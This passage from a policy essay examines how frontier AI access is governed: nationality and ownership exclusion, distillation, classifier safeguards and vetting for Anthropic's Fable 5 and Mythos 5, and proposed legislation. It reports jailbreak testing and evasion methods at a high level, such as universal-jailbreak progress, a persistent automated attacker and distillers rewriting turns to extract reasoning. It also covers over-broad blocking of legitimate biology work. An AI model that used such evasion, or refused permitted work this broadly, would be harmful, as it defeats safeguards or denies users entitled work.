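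Even after verification, a citizen could lend her account to someone else. The rule would therefore burden every honest user while still relying on users not to share their accounts.

Some of the firmest advocates of exclusion would not require users in the United States to prove that they are American. Chris McGuire, a technology and security expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that companies headquartered in China should not have access to frontier models, wherever they operate. A proposal in Just Security would target the laboratories that copy models, the staff who run the copying and the operators of the relays.

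### The sales to Singapore

Anthropic's competitors have not adopted even its ownership rule. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies. Constantin's *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026) reports that all three parent companies were on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which names companies that the United States accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

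The sales were legal because the 1260H list does not ban American companies from selling to the firms on it. The list limits what the Pentagon may buy, under procurement restrictions that take effect in 2026 and 2027, and it harms a listed company's reputation. Alibaba is contesting its listing in court.

Export controls did not stop the sales either. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units*, the controls apply to specified organisations and places, and Singapore is largely unrestricted. A subsidiary incorporated there can sign contracts that its parent in mainland China cannot. The Commerce Department had also long held that remote use of software is not an export, so blacklisting the subsidiary would not clearly have stopped it from sending prompts.

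OpenAI defended the sales on principle. It said it blocks direct access from China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for distillation. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the Financial Times, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. By nationality it meant a company's origin, not an individual's citizenship. OpenAI also said it would rather the world use AI shaped by democratic values than AI under authoritarian control, according to JawaPos' *OpenAI dan Google Jual Model AI ke Afiliasi Raksasa Teknologi Tiongkok* (2026). A Chinese company that cannot buy an American model will probably use a Chinese one.

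Google said that its policies forbid distillation, but conceded that skilled users can easily get around geographical limits. McGuire could accept this and draw the opposite conclusion, since ownership rules exist because geography is a weak test.

Supporters and opponents of exclusion can both cite the case of Alibaba. In June or July (reports differ), OpenAI suspended access for users affiliated with Alibaba after it suspected distillation, and told the US government. OpenAI can argue that its monitoring worked because it knew the customer. Anthropic, which refuses Alibaba as a customer, told Congress that Alibaba had still generated more than 28 million exchanges with Claude through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts.

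A supporter of exclusion would answer that OpenAI acted only after it saw signs of copying, when it had already delivered the answers. Monitoring also does not address the compulsion argument, because OpenAI can see the questions its customer asks but not what the parent company later does with the replies.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules on conduct. From 20 November 2026, it forbids anyone to train competing models on its models' answers, whether for themselves or for someone else, or to commission others to do so, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). These changes restrict what customers do, so a Chinese-owned company that follows them could remain a customer.

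Sales of AI access to Chinese-controlled firms may grow. On 19 November, CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026) reported that members of Congress wanted Microsoft to explain talks that could let ByteDance use OpenAI's models through Azure. Anthropic said in July that it was the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled firms. As long as that holds, its rule costs it revenue while its rivals serve the same customers. This is the best argument for replacing voluntary rules with a law that binds every provider.

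### Raising the cost of access

None of these advocates expects a perfect seal. Just Security describes private defences as triage, since operators of fraudulent accounts replace the banned ones within hours, and blames an imbalance between "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost". A laboratory keeps going as long as

V > C + pF

where V is what the access is worth to it, C is what it spends on getting in, F is the penalty if the United States punishes it, and p is the chance of that happening. At present C is modest and F is close to zero.

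Country blocks, ownership rules and identity checks all raise C. The laboratory has to find people to pass the checks, rent relays and buy accounts, and it loses time whenever a provider shuts some of these down. Sanctions would raise F. Just Security proposes first putting DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on the Entity List, then sanctioning the people and relay operators behind the campaigns, and finally blocking the laboratories' assets and threatening foreign companies that help them. It acknowledges that this would disrupt businesses that rely on Chinese models and that Beijing might retaliate by cutting exports of critical minerals.

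The formula also implies that friction protects much less against a single dangerous conversation than against copying a model, though people invoke it for both. A laboratory that copies a model incurs C repeatedly, while an attacker who wants one piece of exploit code incurs it once.

V depends on what alternatives are available. The Decoder doubted in 2025 that Anthropic's ownership rule would have much effect in China while Chinese companies could get by with their own models. It expected the rule to matter once American training runs became far larger than any possible on Chinese hardware. If that is right, then however many users evade it, exclusion does little while the American lead is narrow and becomes more useful as the lead widens.

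### Nationality as a sign of intent

Critics of passport-based rules reasonably object that a passport is very weak evidence of what someone intends to do. According to Meduza, one Russian citizen who lost his account after uploading his passport was living in New Zealand on a four-year visa and paying for Claude to use at work. Other people with Russian documents reported the same from Georgia and Armenia. Some Russians abroad left because they opposed their government. A rule that excludes them would still admit an American hired by Russian intelligence, which can choose agents with suitable passports.

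Those closures may have had nothing to do with nationality. Yuri Brisov, a partner at the firm Digital & Analogue Partners, told Kommersant that he saw no campaign against Russians. He thought Anthropic was suppressing irregular payment and access schemes everywhere, and that Russians were affected because many of them need a VPN and a middleman to subscribe. His explanation fits the cases in Russia better than the one in New Zealand. Whatever the cause, an honest customer lost a service he had paid for, and Anthropic gave him no reason.

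Supporters can reply that the compulsion argument does not depend on intent. This is persuasive for a company, because the state can put pressure on its headquarters, which can instruct every subsidiary. It is weaker for an individual abroad. Her government might threaten her relatives or her right to return, but no parent company can order her to comply, and if she uses a chatbot only for her own work, she may have nothing worth demanding.

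Supporters of these exclusions can also argue that screening by country is cheap and long established. Providers can check IP addresses at almost no cost and without troubling most users, and American sanctions have restricted dealings based on location and ownership for decades. The deemed export rule offers a precedent for screening by nationality, but it applies to people such as laboratory staff, whose employers know them by name and already hold their immigration papers. Extending it to chatbot users would mean collecting such papers from millions of strangers, which is neither cheap nor long established. The argument therefore supports country blocks and ownership rules well but offers little support for nationality rules.

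## The case for restricting the dangerous capability and vetting its users

The main alternative to excluding people is to limit what the model will do. A company offers the model to everyone but blocks its dangerous uses, except for people and organisations it has approved for a stated purpose. An American student and a Russian engineer living in Georgia would get the same Claude, and it would refuse to write either of them a working attack on a hospital's network. A security firm that the hospital pays to test its defences could apply to have that use unblocked.

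This plan does not stop people from acting for barred users, but it limits what they can pass on. The engineer in Ohio who emails Claude's answers to a client abroad can send only what the filters let through. If nationality were the only safeguard, she could send him any answer the model can produce.

The plan works only for hosted models, since anyone who holds the weights can run a copy without the filters. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) expects Washington to use its influence over hosted models to give different countries different versions of the same model, so limits on capability need not replace rules about countries. Anthropic already limits capability and refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies.

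### One model sold two ways

Anthropic followed this plan with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with two levels of safeguards. The most important safeguards on Fable 5 are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor live conversations and stop the main model from answering when they detect a forbidden use. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. According to Anthropic, when a classifier blocks a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice.

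Classifiers are hard to calibrate because many requests fall between the plainly harmless, such as fixing a spelling mistake on a web page, and the plainly dangerous, such as chaining several exploits together. For example, attackers and defenders both want to find the flaws in a program. If a classifier blocked only the plainly dangerous requests, an attacker could get past it by making a request sound slightly more innocent. Anthropic therefore also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

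When attacks are rare, a cautious filter blocks mostly legitimate requests. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers send 100 of every million requests, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 requests from attackers and 9,999 from everyone else, so about 99% of the blocked requests are legitimate. A stricter filter might catch the one attack request it missed, but it would also block thousands more legitimate ones.

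The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak unlocks requests in the margin, which are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a single dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classifies every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

An attacker can also split a job into many requests that each look innocent, which is one reason for Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for models at this level. The company promised not to train models on the stored data and to log each time a person reads it.

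### Testing the safeguards

Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic. In its own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, though nobody in those tests was trying to get round them. An unnamed outside partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing.

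Anthropic also tested Fable 5 against a persistent automated attacker, which had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could rewind or restart whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. The company said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on complex and realistic tasks, which suggests that the attacker succeeded on some simpler ones.

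Two outside results were less favourable. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive was warning officials about his researchers' technique. These results deserve more weight than the thousand uneventful hours, because a safeguard has to hold against the best attackers.

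Anthropic's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but the developers trained it against that technique, so the figure does not measure how well it would block one that nobody has reported. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. It aims to make jailbreaking so slow and costly that it can detect jailbreaks before anyone uses them at scale.

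If some jailbreaks are inevitable, companies and governments need a way to judge how bad each one is, and in June they had none. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

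Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point because weaker models produced the same results. Officials worried about the underlying model might still have acted, but they would have had to say which score concerned them.

Filters are better suited to preventing attacks than to preventing copying, because each request in a distillation campaign can look innocent. Fable 5's classifiers also check for distillation, but Opus 4.8 still answers flagged requests, and its answers may be worth copying too. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, new API accounts using the next version can no longer rewrite Claude's earlier turns in a conversation while keeping the record of its thinking, which distillers had done to extract that thinking. A company that fears copying still has good reason to refuse customers it knows to be rivals.

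### The cost in blocked work

Fable 5's filters sent requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they affected some users far more than others. Someone planning a holiday would probably never notice them. A molecular biologist would have lost Fable 5 for most of her work, because at launch the filters redirected most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic blocked so much because Mythos 5 had outperformed specialised models in a test of predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's outer shell. Gene therapists need that skill, but someone designing a dangerous virus would need it too.

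Anthropic has since narrowed the filters, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, mainly for everyday health questions and teaching. If the new filters protect as well as the old ones, most of what the old ones stopped was harmless. Professional biologists gained much less. Anthropic still advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development, and describes its blocks as "intentionally broad".

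In September, Fable 5.1 brought a similar change for programmers. The cybersecurity filters now interrupt them about 60% less per session in Anthropic's coding tool, partly because Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for software vulnerabilities, though it still won't write exploits for them. In June, the Amazon researchers had mostly got a list of vulnerabilities out of Fable 5. Within about three months, then, Anthropic was offering everyone much of the behaviour that had set off the government's order. Either the June reaction was excessive or the September release was lax. Weaker models had found the same flaws, which favours the first explanation.

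The company also decides what counts as dangerous. Anthropic at first restricted some work on building advanced AI models in Fable 5 without telling the user. It estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune. After complaints, it made the restriction visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". The restriction may well slow reckless developers, but it also hinders Anthropic's competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose shaped it. Even a well-designed filter has this problem if its designer has a commercial interest in what it blocks.

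### Who gets the unfiltered capability

Anthropic began vetting users of dangerous capabilities two months before Fable 5. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that received Claude Mythos Preview in April, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and expected partners to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to test systems by attacking them. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Until the developers repaired it, knowing about the flaw would have been as useful to an attacker as to them.

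Anthropic did not select partners by nationality. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported on 2 June that Anthropic was admitting 150 more organisations from 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The export order came ten days later, and foreign partners have had more difficulty since. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only American organisations could use it, though the company said it was working with the government to admit others.

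Security teams can apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers of access for different kinds of work since 6 October. Glasswing members moved into the Specialized Access tier. Biologists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, where approval loosens only the biology filters, so a vaccine researcher does not gain help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current version is available only to organisations that have passed one of these reviews.

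OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber also vets security researchers and organisations. A user enrolled in it described Anthropic's programme as similar in a blog post reposted by bubbles.town. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that such schemes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Two of the original Glasswing partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. A smaller competitor without access would have had reason to feel that Anthropic had favoured its larger rivals.

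In late June OpenAI went further and, at the government's request, limited access to a whole model. It told the government which partners were getting GPT-5.6 early. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". By 8 July the government had cleared a broad launch, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Access was vetted, but the restriction covered the whole model instead of only its dangerous capability, so for those two weeks the public could not use GPT-5.6 even for harmless tasks.

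### Vetting by conduct instead of passport

A company that approves an organisation still relies on that organisation to decide which employees may use the model. AI laboratories must make the same decision about their own staff. American firms in defence, aerospace and chipmaking have long used technology control plans, which are written rules on who may reach controlled technology and under what conditions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that AI laboratories adopt these plans and record prompts and answers. Other firms record who opened which file, but an AI model can produce controlled information on request.

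The article takes its main test from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American arms rules. Under one section, nationality alone does not bar someone from military technical data. For certain transfers, a company must either rely on a clearance from the host government or screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The company examines what a person does and whom she deals with, and looks more closely if she could do more harm in her job.

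An American AI laboratory might employ three Chinese citizens on work visas. One designs the phone app and uses only publicly available models. The laboratory checks her immigration status and looks for her name on government lists of restricted people. It has no reason to be concerned if she flies to Chengdu every year to see her parents.

Her colleague runs hacking tests on unreleased models, which may have few safeguards. The laboratory asks about his travel, finances and contacts, and logs what he asks the models. A yearly family visit would probably not count against him, but a paid advisory post with a state-backed company in Shenzhen probably would. He may also need an export licence, because a test could reveal controlled technology to him and the exceptions for citizens of partner countries do not cover Chinese citizens. If he does, the laboratory must keep him away from the controlled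 work until the licence arrives.

The third can copy the model's weights or disable its safeguards. To vet her, the laboratory would draw on the government's guidelines for security clearances, which cover foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. She would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the laboratory would keep checking her for as long as she held the job. It might reasonably turn her down even if she had done nothing wrong.

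The June order made no such distinctions. It barred all three from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but would not have applied to an American in the third job who owed money to a foreign intelligence officer.

Nationality still matters under conduct-based vetting. US policy is to deny Chinese citizens licences for military technical data, so Just Security expects laboratories to keep them out of some work designed to draw weapons information from a model. The vetting also treats continuing contact with a country's nationals as a warning sign, which applies to nearly everyone with family there. A nervous security officer could fail every Chinese applicant on this ground and still claim to be judging conduct.

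Even so, this approach does much less harm than exclusion. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A laboratory that barred all its foreign staff from its best models would lose many of the people who build those models and repair their safeguards.

### Where this position needs a law

Companies can filter and vet voluntarily, but a rival can attract customers by doing less. Anthropic has called for binding rules that apply equally to every leading developer, but it has not always pushed hard for them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

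The government also lacks a power suited to the problem. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" when the government wanted Fable 5 withdrawn. The office was announcing a bill that would require AI systems to have a shutdown capability.

Officials already influence who counts as a trusted partner, largely in private. The White House finished its voluntary framework for new models in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warns that an administration could secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened. But a company that OpenAI or Anthropic turned away at the government's request would have no published standard to appeal to, whichever party held the White House. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions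 on models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

State law also complicates staff vetting. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a worker's background must tell her what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and let her request a copy of the report. These protections are sensible for ordinary jobs, but they can reveal to a suspected agent what investigators know. Just Security suggests letting the government withhold sensitive findings and send laboratories only a recommendation, or overriding the state rules for a few defined jobs.

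Three bills on the most advanced models were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
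| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to what this position needs, because government staff would test a model and its safeguards before anyone, including the developer's own employees, used it. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, though that seems aimed more at models that misbehave than at people who misuse them. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, and Anthropic went from Mythos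 Preview to Mythos 5.2 in less than eight months.

The FRONTIER Act would require less of developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the July version would have required them to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. The July text defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Many attacks that a jailbreak might make easier, such as locking one hospital's records for ransom, would probably fall below that threshold.

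As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills regulate models and developers but do not specify whom a company should approve for a dangerous capability. A regulator that can refuse a release could presumably allow one on condition that only vetted users get the unfiltered version. Companies would still lack a common standard for vetting, and rejected applicants might have nowhere to appeal. Only the SAFE AI draft has a Republican sponsor. Any of the three bills that does not pass before this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

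### When an approved partner leaks

An approved partner can do what the engineer in Ohio does, but with the unfiltered model. An employee might sell answers or lend out a login, or an intruder might steal one. Some form of this has already happened, when an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was offering it only to selected organisations. Such a leak does more damage than a borrowed Fable 5 account because the recipient gets the capability that the filters exist to withhold.

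Supporters of vetting can reply that it leaves far fewer people to watch. A nationality rule would let every American use whatever the model could do. Anthropic had about 200 Glasswing organisations in June, while hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5. It can investigate 200 organisations properly, and SecurityWeek reports that it wants new ones to meet strict security requirements. But 200 organisations may employ hundreds of thousands of people, and a foreign intelligence service that learned which organisations had access would know where to recruit. The number of organisations is also growing because defenders everywhere need these tools, and each hospital or water company that gains access makes the scheme more useful but also makes a leak more likely.

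Logging is the next safeguard. If prompts and answers stay on file for 30 days, Anthropic can trace strange requests to one organisation and perhaps one login. Recent changes have weakened this protection. Anthropic is introducing a system in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had an agreement to store nothing can keep it, even for Mythos 5.2. These customers had good reasons to want privacy, but if one of their employees leaks answers, the employer holds the evidence or there is none. A log of prompts also would not show that an employee had emailed an answer to somebody else.

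Limiting what a model can be used for may help most, because it reduces what can leak. In August Anthropic began building Mythos 5 into security tools for teams defending hospitals, utilities and banks, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that users get only certain results, such as a description of a flaw or a patch for it, and that the model rejects requests to steal data. Someone who borrowed such an account could not simply order an attack, but could still get a list of unrepaired flaws, and a skilled attacker could write the exploits.

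## The case for keeping access open across borders

Defenders of open access doubt that the United States has something its rivals cannot get elsewhere, as both exclusion and vetting assume. They also point to the burden that barriers place on honest users, allied governments and American companies. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) set out the argument at length on 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alvin Wang Graylin is a fellow at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and Jon Rosenwasser is a former chief financial officer of the US intelligence community.

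### Why denial might fail

Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that a model as good at hacking as Mythos could give a hostile group real advantages if its safeguards failed. But they doubt that the United States can keep such abilities to itself, citing the results of its limits on chip sales. After three years of increasingly tight limits, Chinese laboratories had narrowed the gap and were working at or near the frontier for a fraction of the cost. Graylin and Rosenwasser suspect that the limits even helped China by pushing it to build its own cheaper models and give the weights away.

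Supporters of open access expect controls on hosted models to backfire. A government can restrict access to enriched uranium without disrupting anyone's business, but hundreds of millions of people rely on commercial AI. A sudden cut-off shows foreign governments and companies that American AI is unreliable, so they look for a substitute. The easiest to find is a Chinese model that they can download and run themselves. American companies then lose customers, and hostile groups can use the substitute too.

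The chip evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how fast Chinese laboratories would have moved with unlimited American chips. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, replies that well-targeted controls "need not be perfect to be powerful", since they raise China's costs and buy time. One of Graylin and Rosenwasser's own examples may also weaken their argument. When Washington allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it, to steer demand towards Chinese chips. If Beijing wants self-sufficiency even when it can buy American chips, open access may do little to slow that effort.

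Others accept that controls leak and conclude that the United States needs more of them. In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House assumes that people will get around any single control. It suggests combining limits on computing power, limits on what users can ask a model and at what scale, and checks on who uses the model through the cloud. An adversary would find it much harder to evade all of these at once.

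Graylin and Rosenwasser would rather regulate AI at home. American officials often resist this because they fear that an unregulated China would race ahead. But Chinese companies must pass a security assessment and register a generative model before offering it to the public, and China's AI industry still grew quickly under these rules. More than 700 large models had completed the registration by the end of 2025.

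Testing before release would have been a better safeguard against the Amazon jailbreak than a nationality rule, but it would do little to stop a foreign laboratory from copying a model by querying it. If nobody can stop dangerous abilities from spreading, American tests can only delay the spread unless other countries run similar tests. Graylin and Rosenwasser favour cooperation "where the stakes are shared" but do not say what China would have to agree to.

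### What allies lost

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone, so allies and Americans lost the same access. Governments that wanted Mythos had a separate complaint. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that on 1 July a European Commission spokesman was still looking forward to talks about getting access, and said the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

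Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British companies had been testing Fable 5 and hospitals piloting it when "a foreign government" switched it off. Bracy quotes him in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, along with Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who said a country that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The model had been public for only three days, so few hospitals can have come to depend on it. Carns and Retailleau were objecting mainly to how easily Washington could do the same to a model that people did depend on.

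Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. He told reporters on 14 June that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but that Canada would be at fault if it didn't "build out and diversify" (Los Angeles Times, *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). He compared reliance on a few models to the interconnected risks behind the 2008 financial crisis. He also said that information was still flowing well between Canadian and American officials (Dayanc, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*, 2026). In a speech in Dublin, he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI".

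The G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that President Emmanuel Macron argued nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let approved countries or companies outside the United States use advanced American models. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pitched the idea, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations.

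The joint statement promised much less. It included a request for officials to study how advanced AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Not every ally was hostile. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly.

Allies' access remained uncertain after June. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The institute did not get Mythos 5.1, although it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The administration had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026)). Britain is a close ally, and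 the institute had made progress towards a jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief test. Keeping new models from the institute for even a few weeks could leave flaws in their safeguards undiscovered.

### Whether customers are leaving

Several developers used the order to advertise alternatives. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day, with weights that anyone could download, and promoted it as access without borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" for its Fugu Ultra model. Graylin and Rosenwasser call such releases responses to the order, but the order can have affected only their timing and marketing, because a laboratory can't train a large model that quickly.

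Usage figures show a shift towards Chinese models, but most of it came before the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The order came on 12 June, so it can't explain most of that fall. The article also cites the rising price of closed models as a cause.

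OpenRouter's users are also unusual, since people who choose it already want to switch between models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports on customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Among those that paid for AI, the share paying for platforms that host open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, which Fortune describes as at least a minor shift. Many of these companies are American, and the June order gave them no special reason to fear a rule against foreigners.

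Russia has had tighter restrictions for longer. Sostav's *90% россиян могли потерять доступ к Claude* reports an estimate by the firm ArchiTech AI that Chinese models' share of requests grew from 15.4% in May 2026 to 38% in November. This fits the prediction that people who lose American models turn to Chinese ones. But supporters of exclusion want to bar Russia, and they would be content for its companies to use weaker models. They would worry much more about the same shift in Canada or Germany.

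Predictions for allied countries vary. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said the order showed that the administration's programme to offer allies bundles of American chips, models and tools "is no longer relevant to decision makers", according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, thought the order might be a one-off, but he expected companies to plan for losing a supplier.

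So far most allied governments have stayed close to Washington while developing alternatives. On 15 November nine countries, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, signed an American-led declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Canada did not sign. The declaration covers areas such as energy, logistics and infrastructure, so signing it does not show that a government trusts Washington to keep hosted models available. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that would gain if governments lacked that trust, told Axios that governments had decided to use American technology where possible and to develop their own alternatives where it was not.

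The push for home-grown models also began before the order. Earlier in June, the European Commission and Canada had each announced a plan to reduce reliance on American technology. The order strengthened the case for these plans, but it is too early to say whether any of them will produce a competitive model.

Chinese models also carry risks. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that companies subject to American export law can break it by how they use a Chinese model. A company can keep weights it has already downloaded, but Beijing could stop the release of the next version, and its draft export rules from October would control transfers of models abroad. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that China would not want models at Mythos's level to be open either. If he is right, free Chinese models may stop improving at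 about the point where they would matter most.

### The researchers who come from abroad

A rule against foreign users also applies to the staff who build the models. Defenders of openness cite several figures, which count different groups.

| Figure | Group counted | Date | Cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% | Leading US-based AI researchers who were foreign-born or foreign-educated (CSET) | July 2023 | Just Security |
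| More than two-thirds | Top-tier AI researchers working in the United States who trained abroad (MacroPolo) | Not given | Graylin and Rosenwasser |
| 38%, up from 29% five years earlier | Authors at leading AI conferences worldwide who took their first degree in China (MacroPolo) | 2024 | Just Security |
| 72% | China-educated AI researchers who work at US institutions (MacroPolo) | Not given | Just Security |

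None of these figures measures the share of researchers whom the June order barred. The order did not bar naturalised citizens or green card holders, and many researchers who arrived as students have since become one or the other. Foreign-educated researchers also include people born in the United States who studied abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the order barred most American laboratories' engineers from their own best models, and put the foreign-born share of technical staff at up to 70% at leading laboratories. Their claim about the order overstates the evidence, since birthplace does not settle legal status and Just Security notes that the companies do not publish such figures.

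Still, a laboratory could not easily replace even a third of its engineers. Just Security also cites a report that officials had considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from the most advanced models, but left this out of the June executive order because industry objected. China recruits researchers, including people with no ties to the country, through state programmes such as Qiming. It is not known whether the June order has driven anyone away, or whether it will. Vetting staff by the sensitivity of their jobs would avoid most of this risk.

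### Whether open access helps attackers more

The obvious objection to open access is that criminals and hostile states get it too. Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts this case but adds that the operators' own tools and skills also mattered.

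Supporters of open access argue that attackers will get similar tools anyway, so the time before then is best spent fixing software flaws. In June, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. They said that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing rapidly.

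Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist now at the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. He wants as many defenders as possible to have AI tools "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way". He compares this to open-source software, whose published code lets both defenders and attackers look for flaws.

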